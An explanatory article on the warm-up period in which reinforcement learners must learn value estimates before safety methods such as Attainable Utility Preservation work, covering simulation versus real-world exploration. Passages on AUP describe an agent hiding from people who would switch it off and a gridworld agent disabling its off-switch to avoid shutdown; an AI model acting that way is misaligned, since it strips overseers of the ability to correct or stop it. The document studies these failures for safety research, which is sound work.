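# The warm-up phase of a learning agent: simulation, the real world and safety

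## Why some agents must learn before they can act safely

The warm-up phase of a learning agent is the period in which the agent gathers the information its safety method needs. The need for this phase arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score, and uses that score to adjust what it does next. Some methods for keeping such an agent from doing damage estimate how each action would change what the agent can achieve later. A new agent has to learn these estimates from experience, and until it has, the protection is missing or unreliable.

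Designers can let an agent gain the experience it needs to act safely in the real world or in a development environment. A development environment is any setting built for training where mistakes don't affect the outside world, such as a simulator or an isolated copy of a computer system. Lessons from a simulator may not hold outside it, and a mistake in the real world may be permanent. "Warm-up" is only a descriptive name for this learning period, and researchers had worked on parts of the problem for years under other names.

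### How a reinforcement learner works

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in (for example, which room a robot is in and how full its battery is), and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and the reward function $R$ gives the score for taking an action in a state. At time $t$ the agent observes state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$, receives the reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ and arrives in a new state. The designer writes $R$, but the agent usually has to learn about $T$ by acting.

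What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight at $\gamma = 0.99$ but almost nothing at $\gamma = 0.9$, so an agent with the lower setting almost ignores slow consequences, good or bad.

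A policy is the agent's way of behaving. It assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$. The Q-value, or value estimate once the agent has learned an approximation to it, rates a single action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

This is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. For the best possible policy, it is written $Q^*$. An agent that had $Q^*$ could act without planning by always picking the action with the largest value.

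Q-learning is a simple way to approximate $Q^*$ from experience. After each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent corrects one entry in its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of that difference the agent corrects in each update.

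A cleaning robot starts in a hallway, can go from there to the kitchen, and can go from the kitchen to its charging dock, where it earns 10 points and the run ends. Every estimate starts at 0, with $\gamma$ set to 0.9 and $\alpha$ to 0.5. On the first run, moving into the kitchen earns nothing and leads to a room whose estimates are all 0, so the hallway estimate stays at 0. Docking then raises the kitchen estimate to 5. On the second run, the hallway estimate rises to 2.25, half of 0.9 times 5, and the kitchen estimate rises to 7.5. After many runs, the hallway and kitchen estimates approach their correct values, 9 and 10. Information about the reward travels back one step per visit, which is part of why even small worlds take thousands of runs to learn.

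Now suppose the hallway also has an open door to the cellar stairs, and that a fall loses the robot 100 points and ends the run. The robot has never gone through the door, so its estimate for doing so is 0, the same as for an untried door into an empty cupboard. One fall lowers the estimate to −50, but the update rule could not have lowered it before then. A neural network in place of the table can generalize from one staircase to another, but it still needs training data about at least one staircase.

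### Why a learner tries actions it does not understand

A robot that always chose the action with the highest estimate would never touch the cellar door, but it would never find a shorter way to the dock either, because it would repeat the first thing that worked. Learning agents therefore explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that look less than ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment.

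The most common exploration method is ε-greedy. With probability ε the agent acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. Early in training, ε can be very high. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained agents for a million steps in small test worlds from DeepMind. For one of their two algorithms, they lowered ε linearly from 1.0 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps in nearly every world. That agent began by acting entirely at random and took random actions on nearly half of its training steps.

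Q-learning provably reaches the correct values in a finite world if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. To meet this condition at the cellar door, the agent would have to fall down the stairs again and again, which nobody would accept from a real robot in a real house.

Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent following one exploratory plan over many steps could do more harm than one acting at random, because a coherent bad plan can take it further. They also thought that a little prior knowledge should make exploration much safer. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

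A Q-learning agent can learn from experience that does not come from the policy it is trying to perfect. That experience can come from random actions, another controller or a simulator, as long as it covers the states and actions that matter. Designers therefore have some choice about where and how the agent gets it.

### The two places and their risks

In its simplest form, the dilemma is that the safeguard depends on estimates, the estimates depend on experience, and the agent must get that experience somewhere.

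A legged robot is inherently unstable, and it can learn to walk well only by trying a wide range of movements, many of them unsafe. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) explains that a robot that learns on real ground will probably fall and may break. If it learns in a simulator instead, the finished policy may not work on the real robot, because real sensors are noisy or the simulator was not realistic enough. PEARLS Lab's 2026 lecture slides, *simulations and reality*, list danger to humans and wear on the robot among the reasons to avoid exploring directly in the real world. Some real-world mistakes also lead to traps, which are states from which the agent can never recover the value it had before.

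Training in a simulator avoids those problems, but what the agent learns may not hold in the real world. Asked whether an agent trained in simulation transfers to reality, PEARLS Lab answers "not really (for now)" and advises building the simulation as close to reality as possible. Agents can fail even in new simulated environments. OATML (2019), a machine learning group at Oxford, trained agents on a limited number of small grid worlds containing lava, then tested them on new ones. Agents that performed perfectly in training could still walk into the lava in the test, although both sets of grids came from the same distribution. A real building differs from its simulation in more ways than these grids differ from each other.

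In 2016, Amodei and colleagues made an early proposal for combining simulation with real-world exploration, under the heading "Simulated Exploration". They reasoned that moving more exploration into a simulator leaves less opportunity for catastrophe, but that some real exploration will probably always be necessary because no simulator captures complex situations perfectly. The agent might therefore learn about danger in simulation and then explore the real world under a more conservative policy. The proposal was one paragraph in a survey of possible approaches, which also included learning from demonstrations, staying within regions known to be safe, and asking a human before risky actions. They included no experiment and did not explain how the agent or its designers would tell which of the things it learned about danger in simulation were true in the real world.

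### Harm while learning and harm from a finished policy

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* distinguished two problems that discussions of unsafe agents often conflate. It classified them by where in the process things went wrong and illustrated both with an office cleaning robot.

A robot trying out ways to mop might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The designer's objective may have been good, but the robot could not yet predict the result. This is a failure of safe exploration. A different problem arises when a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water because it stands in the shortest path. This robot can predict what will happen, but its reward function does not penalise it for breaking the vase. The broken vase is a side effect, a harmful change to the world that the agent's stated task neither requires nor penalises. The designer could add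 a penalty for breaking the vase, but a building contains too many other things a robot could ruin to list them all.

More training solves the mop problem but not the vase problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) build this distinction into their definition of side effects in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They study the side effects that would still occur if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for whatever reward function the designer wrote. They class harm caused by the learning algorithm as a safe exploration problem and set it aside.

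*AI Safety Gridworlds* makes the same distinction with two functions. The agent sees a reward function $R$, while the experimenters keep a hidden performance function $R^*$ that represents what they actually want. In the side-effects world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A box stands in its way, and the short route pushes the box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. This carries a 10-point penalty under $R^*$ but none under $R$, so a perfect learner takes the short route. Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem because $R$ and $R^*$ differ.

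In the safe-exploration world of Leike and colleagues, a robot on an island breaks if it enters the water. $R$ and $R^*$ are identical here, so a well-trained robot has good reason to avoid the water. The difficulty is keeping it out of the water while it learns. They defined the problem as building agents that respect safety constraints during normal operation and "also during the initial learning period", which closely describes the warm-up phase. Neither the problem nor its name was new in 2017, as the surveys they cite for it date from 2014 and 2015.

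In the island world, the robot receives its exact distance to the nearest water at every step, which makes its task easier. Someone has already decided what the danger is and built an instrument to measure it. Practical protections often rely on similar knowledge. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a learning helicopter can have a hard-coded rule to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the possible disasters are few and the designers know them all beforehand. Methods against side effects exist because, for most tasks, nobody can list all the possible disasters.

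### Where the cure for one problem creates the other

Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP) is a method of this second sort. It penalises an action for changing the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards (reward functions other than the task's own), compared with doing nothing, and it measures that ability with Q-values. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) showed in small gridworlds that such a penalty can prevent side effects that nobody had specified. But the penalty's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the Q-values. If they all start at 0, the agent initially estimates that smashing a vase affects its abilities no more than standing still does, so the penalty for smashing the vase is 0.

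To get usable numbers for the penalty, Turner and colleagues had the agent explore at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes, during which the penalty didn't affect its actions. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes a larger version in a more complex game world, where preparation took 1.1 million of 5 million training steps before the penalty was added to the agent's reward. The paper acknowledges that AUP "can still make expensive mistakes during training". Such mistakes are harmless in a game, but a factory robot on the same schedule would spend its first million steps without the penalty and could break things its designers had forgotten to mention.

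So a method aimed at the vase problem brings back a worse version of the mop problem, because the usual protections for exploration depend on knowing what to protect. The 2019 paper says that AUP should be compatible with techniques for safe exploration. That is plausible, but its experiments examine the trained agent's behaviour and don't test the combination. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops AUP further by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and tuning the strength of the penalty while the system runs. A ready-made scoring function could shorten the warm-up, provided someone has already shown that its scores are right for the environment where the agent will act.

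Schimpf and Fluri (2022), in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, describe a dilemma for AUP and two related methods, all of which need what the paper calls a "warm-up" period. If the warm-up takes place in a development environment, the method may not generalise to the real world, but if it takes place in the real world, nothing rules out a catastrophe before it ends. (They count harm done during learning as a side effect, although the definition from Lindner and colleagues excludes it.) They argue that any agent meant for the real world will at some point encounter it for the first time, and will probably not be fully prepared because no development environment contains everything in the world. Even a simple errand can go terribly wrong, as when a robot sent for coffee tramples a child in its path. They conclude that the safeguard must work fully from the agent's first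 contact with the real world.

Schimpf and Fluri argue that having an earlier version of the agent make that first contact does not solve the problem, because the earlier version would face the same problem if it could take the same actions, and the new version would still be unprepared if the earlier one's actions were more limited.

They offered arguments but no experiments. The most doubtful step is the inference that an incomplete environment leaves the agent unprepared. Every simulator leaves out most of the world, but an omission matters only if the safeguard's estimates depend on it. For example, a simulated kitchen does not need weather, but if its vases never break, the agent will learn that dropping one changes nothing.

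## What side-effect methods must learn before they work

AUP depends on many estimated Q-values. For every auxiliary reward, in every state it might reach, the agent needs the value of each action it could take and the value of doing nothing.

### The AUP penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, imagine a designer who writes a reward function $R$, watches the agent, notices a mistake and corrects the function. The correction doesn't help if the agent has already wrecked an expensive machine. Nobody can tell the agent in advance what the corrected reward function will be, so the auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$ stand in for it. This assumes that actions which spoil one goal usually spoil many others. Spilt paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor.

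The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\, Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \,\right|$$

where $\varnothing$ is the no-op. Each Q-value is the most auxiliary reward the agent could expect if it took that action now and then pursued $R_i$ and nothing else. Because of the absolute value, gains in ability count as much as losses. That looks odd until one considers an agent that is about to lose power. By hiding from the people who want to switch it off, it keeps the ability to earn almost everything, and a penalty on losses alone would let this pass.

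The agent then trains on its task reward minus a scaled version of the penalty:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and choosing it before deployment is a separate problem. Because the size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary, dividing by the scale expresses the penalty as a fraction of what the agent could have achieved after doing nothing. An action that destroys all of the agent's abilities has a scaled penalty of exactly 1. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal had this penalty because it ended the episode. It also earned the agent 1 point, so the net reward for finishing the task was $1 - \lambda$, and agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished.

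The method compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the agent's current state. Turner and colleagues rejected two simpler baselines. Comparing with the starting state would penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the moving hands of a clock. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted would give a robot that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt a reason to put it back, because the vase breaks in that world. The stepwise comparison avoids both problems, but the agent must also learn a value for inaction in every state it visits.

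### What the penalty looks like before training

Take a single auxiliary reward that pays 1 point per step while a vase is intact, with a discount factor of 0.9. Doing nothing keeps the vase intact and is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Stepping aside is also worth 10, and breaking the vase is worth 0. The correct penalties are therefore 0 for stepping aside and 10 for breaking the vase. What the agent computes depends on which of the three values it has learned, if every estimate starts at 0:

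| Values learned so far | Q, no-op | Q, step aside | Q, break vase | Penalty, step aside | Penalty, break vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No-op only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| No-op and stepping aside | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that has learned nothing receives no penalty for any action. (Strictly, the scaled penalty is undefined, because the scale is also 0.) An agent that has learned only the value of the no-op receives the same penalty for every other action. The penalty gives it a reason to stand still, but doesn't distinguish a harmless action, such as stepping aside, from a harmful one, such as breaking the vase.

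In the third row, the penalties are correct even though the agent has never broken a vase. This is luck, because the estimate for the untried action starts at 0, which happens to be the true value of a broken vase. If the designer had started every estimate at 10, a common trick for encouraging exploration, breaking the vase would carry no penalty until the agent had tried it. With a neural network in place of a table, the starting estimate for an untried action could be almost anything.

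The value of the no-op also takes time to learn. Suppose the agent stands still and each update moves the estimate all the way to its new target. The estimate then goes 1, 1.9, 2.71, and passes 9, which is 90% of the true value, after 22 updates. With a discount factor of 0.996, the true value would be 250, and reaching 90% of it would take 575 updates. In Turner and colleagues' version of the world where a box can end up stuck in a corner, 0.996 worked best. Results got worse as the discount factor moved closer to 1, because the auxiliary values needed more experience. Low discount factors made the values so sensitive to the agent's immediate surroundings that merely moving incurred a large penalty.

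### The warm-up in the first gridworlds

The 2019 experiments used five small worlds in which an episode lasted at most 20 steps. By default the agent had 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. None of them described a side effect. The agent first explored at random for 4,000 episodes, or at most 80,000 steps. In the next 2,000 episodes, it acted on its penalised estimates but still took a random action 20% of the time.

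A single warm-up was enough for all 30 auxiliary rewards because Q-learning can use experience from any behaviour. After each step, the algorithm used the same observation to update all 30 auxiliary tables and the table for the penalised task. The length of the warm-up therefore depended mostly on how long the agent took to cover the world by moving at random. In the box world, five auxiliary rewards were enough, which Turner and colleagues took as support for their hypothesis that the values of different goals rise and fall together.

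After training, the AUP learner reached the goal without pushing the box into the corner or, in another environment, bumping into a pacing human. An ordinary Q-learner did both. However, the tallies cover only the policy at the end of training, so they would leave out a collision with the human in episode 50.

Most of the agents in the comparison were planners that had a perfect model of their world and searched nine steps ahead. The AUP planners still depended on the warm-up, because they all reused the auxiliary Q-values that the learning agent had acquired through its random episodes. A model gives the result of each action, but the penalty also requires the best total the agent could earn on each of 30 arbitrary goals over a long future, which a nine-step search does not supply. The worlds were small enough that the designers could have computed those totals from the perfect model, but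 they did not test this.

Planning fixed one fault that no amount of warm-up could have fixed. In the world called Correction, the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 per step while the agent is on, and the discount factor is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is then worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the choice is between running forever and shutting down. Both Q-values are correct, so the fault lies in the one-step comparison. The planner with the standard AUP penalty compared the two futures several steps later, after inaction had led to shutdown, and the resulting penalty was large enough that it left the switch alone. A planner whose penalty counted only losses of ability still disabled the switch,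 and so did the learning agent unless $\lambda$ was above 1.

Good auxiliary values do not guarantee a good policy. In a footnote to the post *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, Turner discusses a run in which an agent interfered with a human's sushi. He suspected the learning process was at fault, because planning agents given the same learned values and penalty setting behaved well. A later update to the post confirmed his suspicion. A learner has to estimate the value of its penalised task while the penalty is still changing.

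AUP has been proven to converge, on the usual condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. One step of the proof shows that to guarantee a penalty within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, each Q-value must be within $\varepsilon / 2n$ of its own, where $n$ is the number of auxiliary rewards. With 30 auxiliary rewards, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 in the unscaled penalty requires Q-values accurate to about 0.017. This is a worst case in which all 60 errors add up, and in practice many would cancel. The theorem covers only the end of learning, so it doesn't limit how wrong the penalty can be after 100 or 4,000 episodes.

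### Other penalties with the same need

AUP grew partly out of an earlier penalty called relative reachability. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, ask how many states an action puts out of reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[ \gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)} \right]$$

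where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. A state one step away scores close to 1, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. If the agent is now in $s_t$ and would have been in $s'_t$ had it done nothing, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left( R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0 \right)$$

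An agent that pushes the box into a corner can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so it receives a larger penalty than if it had pushed the box somewhere retrievable.

An agent must also learn reachability from experience. Krakovna and colleagues' agent starts by treating each state as reachable only from itself. With those starting values, the penalty is $1/|\mathcal{S}|$ for any action that leads to a different state than the no-op would have, so it again fails to distinguish a harmless action, such as stepping aside, from a harmful one, such as smashing a vase. The agent then learns faster than a Q-learner because each transition it sees updates every pair of states that the new link connects. This shortcut assumes a deterministic environment. The agent also used a perfect model to find out what the no-op would have done. Even with the shortcut and the model,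 the experiments gradually lowered the rate of random actions from 1 to 0 over 9,000 episodes, and only the 1,000 episodes after that had none.

The method compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not tractable beyond gridworlds. A world with a billion states has a billion billion pairs. They suggest using a set of representative states instead, but someone would have to choose states that reveal the damage.

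They also point out that a car on a winding road will crash if it takes the no-op action, which means doing nothing. They worry that spilling a passenger's coffee looks negligible compared with a crash. The no-op is also a problem during the warm-up, because an agent that learns the value of inaction from experience would have to stop steering to learn it.

More recent work still depends on value estimates. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) has the agent estimate Q-values for imagined situations, compare them with the Q-values for doing nothing, and average the losses. The agent doesn't have to break a real vase, but it has to imagine correctly what happens to a vase when it falls. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists three limitations of AUP, the first being that it must compute auxiliary Q-functions. The others are that it has no principled way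 to set $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often the agent does harm.

### A million steps of preparation in SafeLife

The larger AUP experiment used SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It is rewarded for its task but not for sparing existing green patterns, so damage to them serves as a hidden measure of side effects.

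A SafeLife level has billions of states, while the first gridworlds had dozens. Assigning a random reward to every state would have made the auxiliary values too slow to learn, so Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward with more structure. They first had an agent act at random for 100,000 steps to collect screens of the game. They used these screens to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. The autoencoder compressed each screen to one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, they trained a second network to estimate the Q-values for this reward. They then froze that network and trained a new agent on the real task for 3.9 million steps, with the penalty included, while $\lambda$ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

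The million steps in the middle should worry anyone with a real robot. The agent was no longer acting at random but learning to maximize an arbitrary reward, with no penalty to restrain it. This is close to the case Amodei and colleagues warned about, in which a coherent bad plan does more damage than random actions.

The penalty also took effect more slowly than the schedule suggests. At step 1.1 million it had 1% of its final weight, and it did not reach half until about step 3 million of 5 million. Turner and colleagues had a good reason to increase it gradually. If the penalty is too heavy at first, the agent has no time to adapt its behaviour and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. But the gradual increase meant that the agent could do damage with little penalty for a long period after the auxiliary values were ready.

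The results compare AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), without a penalty:

| Task | What earns reward | AUP's side effects as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Building grey cells in marked areas | 27.8% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | Building, with more green patterns in the way | 63% | Lower |
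| append-spawn | Building, while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These reductions are large for a penalty based on one arbitrary number, but they are uneven, and the largest was on the only task for which Turner and colleagues had tuned their settings. In a separate set of runs on that task, also with the default settings, the penalised agent caused just over half of the unpenalised agent's side effects, instead of 27.8%. The data in their appendix suggest that performance depends on which levels the generator happens to produce.

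For each set of runs, Turner and colleagues generated eight levels, trained the agents on them and then tested the agents on the same eight. The auxiliary values therefore had to be right only in levels the agent had trained on. When the researchers raised the number of levels to 16, to 32, and finally to a new level for every episode, side effects tended to increase. AUP still did better than the unpenalised agent at every setting. Even with a new level each episode, one version that compressed the screen to 16 numbers still substantially reduced side effects without losing reward. With the version that compressed the screen to a single number, reward fell as the number of levels increased. The researchers suggest that one number cannot describe so many levels, which makes the auxiliary reward noisier, its values harder to learn and the penalty less meaningful.

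That explanation is a guess, but a detail from the peer review supports it. The draft had blamed the decline on PPO's poor ability to generalise. One reviewer doubted this because the unpenalised agent also used PPO and had not become noticeably worse. The learned penalty was probably what failed to generalise to many levels. Another reviewer pointed out that the runs with larger encodings did not separate the effect of the choice of auxiliary reward from the effect of poorly learned values, so the experiment does not show how much harm came from an inadequate warm-up.

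One of the competing agents had a penalty that needed no warm-up: it lost points for every cell that differed from the start of the level. This penalty didn't depend on Q-values, so it was exact from the first step, though the agent still had to learn how to avoid it. On the three tasks without random yellow cells, the agent caused fewer side effects than AUP on two and also did well on the third, but it earned less reward on all three. When yellow cells appeared at random, it was penalised for changes it hadn't made, and it usually wandered about and earned nothing. The same penalty would also treat moving a crate as just as bad as wedging it in a corner. AUP can tell a reversible change from a permanent one because it uses auxiliary values, which it has to learn during the warm-up.

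### The objection about harm during learning

AUP allows serious mistakes during training because it only shapes the final policy. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the SafeLife paper appeared, called the work ground-breaking but wanted a better case for a side-effect penalty that does not help to avoid mistakes during learning. The draft made clear that this was not AUP's aim but did not discuss how serious the limitation was. Another reviewer doubted that a long period of random exploration would be practical in realistic environments, and noted that some of them have no obvious no-op.

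In their reply, Turner and colleagues promised to say more about the difficulties of scaling up, such as the need for a no-op. They argued that success with an auxiliary reward learned without supervision was a promising sign for harder settings, where there might be too many possible side effects to label. In answer to questions about fairness, they explained that the warm-up came out of the same budget of 5 million steps that the other agents had, so AUP got no extra data. They did not respond to the objection about harm during learning.

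A reviewer asked whether longer training might increase side effects, and Turner and colleagues replied with results from three runs continued to 15 million steps. They concluded that more training did not increase side effects. That conclusion holds for three of the four tasks, since side effects fell by 24%, 53% and 12% on the three without random yellow cells but rose by 17% on the fourth.

Another experiment used the task's own reward as the auxiliary reward, which would have made the warm-up much simpler. The agent did about as much damage as one without a penalty, because breaking green patterns hardly changed its ability to do the task. So the agent needs to learn the value of an auxiliary reward that becomes harder to earn when the side effect happens. A designer who cannot list the side effects cannot check in advance whether a reward meets this condition.

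For future work, the paper proposes training the auxiliary values and the penalised policy at the same time. This would save experience, perhaps a lot, but it would not remove the unprotected period. The 2019 gridworld agent already learned everything from the same steps, and it still began with 4,000 random episodes. A related proposal is to learn only the difference between each action's value and the no-op's. In the vase example, this would prevent every action from receiving a penalty of 10, because the agent would no longer learn one of the two values before the other. But if the estimated differences start at 0, the penalty also starts at 0.

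Turner and colleagues seem to have had simulation in mind as the place for this learning. They write in their broader impact statement that a scalable method would help where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in robotics tasks that already have techniques for moving from simulation to reality.

### Agents that need accurate values

A maximising agent can behave perfectly with badly wrong Q-values, as long as they rank the actions in the right order. If two actions are truly worth 8 and 16 and the agent estimates 4 and 8, it still picks the better one. Side-effect penalties are more sensitive to errors in the size of the values because they subtract one value from another. A different family of cautious agents shows that learning the size of the values can take much longer than learning their order.

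These agents aim for a target, called an aspiration, instead of a maximum. Someone who wants ten apples asks for an expected harvest of ten, and the agent has no reason to pick every apple in the orchard. The hope is that an agent with a flawed reward function will do less damage if it doesn't maximize that reward. When no single action has the right value, the agent chooses randomly between two. With a target of 10 and actions worth 8 and 16, it takes the one worth 16 a quarter of the time, since $0.25 \times 16 + 0.75 \times 8 = 10$.

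If this agent has the undertrained estimates of 4 and 8, both are below the target, so it gets as close as it can by always choosing the action it rates at 8, and it receives 16. Undertraining has made it a maximiser, which its designers were trying to avoid. This happened in a two-month internship project that adapted Q-learning and its neural-network version to aspirations, where the Q-values were too small early in training and the agents favoured maximising actions.

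The agent also has to revise its target as it goes. Subtracting each reward from the target is the obvious method, but it can leave a remainder that nothing can satisfy. An agent that wants 10 and unexpectedly receives 15 would have to lose 5, which may be impossible. The project therefore tried a rescaling rule. The agent works out how far its chosen action's value $Q$ lies between a low value $\underline{Q}$ and a high value $\overline{Q}$ for the same action,

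$$\lambda' = \frac{Q - \underline{Q}}{\overline{Q} - \underline{Q}}$$

and then sets its next target at the same fraction of the range available in the next state. (This $\lambda'$ has nothing to do with AUP's penalty weight.) On paper the rule keeps the average return on target. But it needs all three values to be accurate in size, and errors in any of them carry over to the next target.

In one version, two separately trained agents supplied the high and low values. After 100,000 training steps on a boat-racing world and a repeated slot-machine problem, both agents had settled on their final behaviour, but their Q-values were still too low. The project then extended training to 1 million steps. This made no difference with simple subtraction, which depends less on exact values, but it brought performance with rescaling up to the same level. So on these two problems, learning accurate values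 took up to ten times as much training as learning the final behaviour. On a third problem, an empty grid, the method still did poorly. One possible reason, which the project did not test, is that the low-value agent mostly stayed in a corner while the high-value agent headed for the exit, so the two had learned about different parts of the grid.

These were small experiments in toy worlds, and their exact numbers will not carry over to AUP, but the underlying problem does. AUP's scale partly protects against it. If every value in the vase example is half-learned, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 and the scale is 5, so the scaled penalty is still the correct 1. But the agent learns some values faster than others. If its learned value is 9 for the no-op and 4 for stepping aside, the scaled penalty for stepping aside is 5/9 when it should be 0. The SafeLife version dropped the scale,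 so half-learned values halve the penalty.

### Starting with a model of the world

An agent could skip this learning if somebody gave it a correct model. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) take this route in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, for aspirations with several parts, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. They assume an existing model that lists every state, every action and the probability of every outcome. The world must be finite and fully observable, and the agent can never return to a state it has left. Under these conditions, the agent can calculate exact values without exploring, by working backwards from the final states, where nothing remains to be earned. The algorithm guarantees that the expected totals will meet the aspiration whenever that is possible. The computation needed to prepare for an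 episode grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, so large models are demanding but can still be feasible.

The guarantee applies only to the model. If the model gives a wet floor no chance of making the robot slip, the guarantee doesn't account for slipping. In the gridworld experiments, the planners had perfect models because the world was a computer program they could run. No such program exists for a real house. Someone can write the model by hand, but they have to know beforehand that vases break, and side-effect methods are meant to work without that kind of knowledge. Otherwise the agent must learn the model from data. Dima and colleagues remark in a footnote that their algorithm can easily be adapted to learning, but an agent that learns its model needs a warm-up like the others.

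## What can go wrong when the agent learns in the real world

An agent that explores at random soon takes every action open to it, including the ruinous ones. Suppose a robot often passes through a hallway where it chooses among five equally likely actions, one of which sends it down the cellar stairs for good. It has a 4 in 5 chance of avoiding the stairs on each visit, so the chance that it has fallen after $n$ visits is

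$$1 - 0.8^{\,n}$$

This is about 89% after 10 visits and 99% after 20. AUP's random warm-ups lasted far longer than that.

The obvious remedy is to explore less. If the robot's highest-rated action is harmless and it acts at random only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, its risk per visit falls to $\varepsilon/5$:

| Exploration rate $\varepsilon$ | Risk per visit | Visits until a fall is 90% likely |
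|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 114 |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 1,151 |

Exploring a tenth as often gives the robot about ten times as many visits before it falls. Designers usually lower the rate as training goes on, and then the chance of surviving $n$ visits is a product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon_t}{5}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, the robot has fallen with probability 78% after 1,000 visits and 95% after a million, and the probability approaches 100% as visits continue. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t^2$, it has a 70% chance of never falling, however long it runs. But it then makes fewer than two random choices in the hallway in total, on average, so it will never try most of its actions, and the proof that Q-learning finds the correct values no longer applies. No schedule avoids both problems, because to keep trying every action the robot needs exploration rates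 whose sum grows without limit, and any such schedule drives the survival probability to zero.

A common safety guarantee is that each step of learning is safe with high probability. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) point out in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that the small risk at each step adds up. If each step is 99.9% safe, the chance of at least one dangerous action is 63% after 1,000 steps and over 99% after 5,000. They therefore require a high probability that the entire training run is safe.

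### Two worlds that look the same

Without some outside information, even a cleverer agent can't be sure of choosing its experiments well enough to avoid the ruinous action.

A robot faces two buttons in one of two possible worlds. In world A, pressing the left button traps the robot with no points forever, while pressing the right button gives it 1 point per step forever. In world B, the buttons are swapped. Waiting gives no points, and the two worlds look identical until the robot presses a button.

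The robot can act only on what it has observed, so until its first press it behaves the same way in both worlds. Suppose it will eventually press a button, and it presses left first with probability $p$. It then enters the trap with probability $p$ in world A and $1-p$ in world B, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. Choosing by a fair coin toss makes both probabilities 1/2, which minimizes the larger of the two. A robot that never presses a button stays out of the trap, but it earns nothing and never learns which world it is in.

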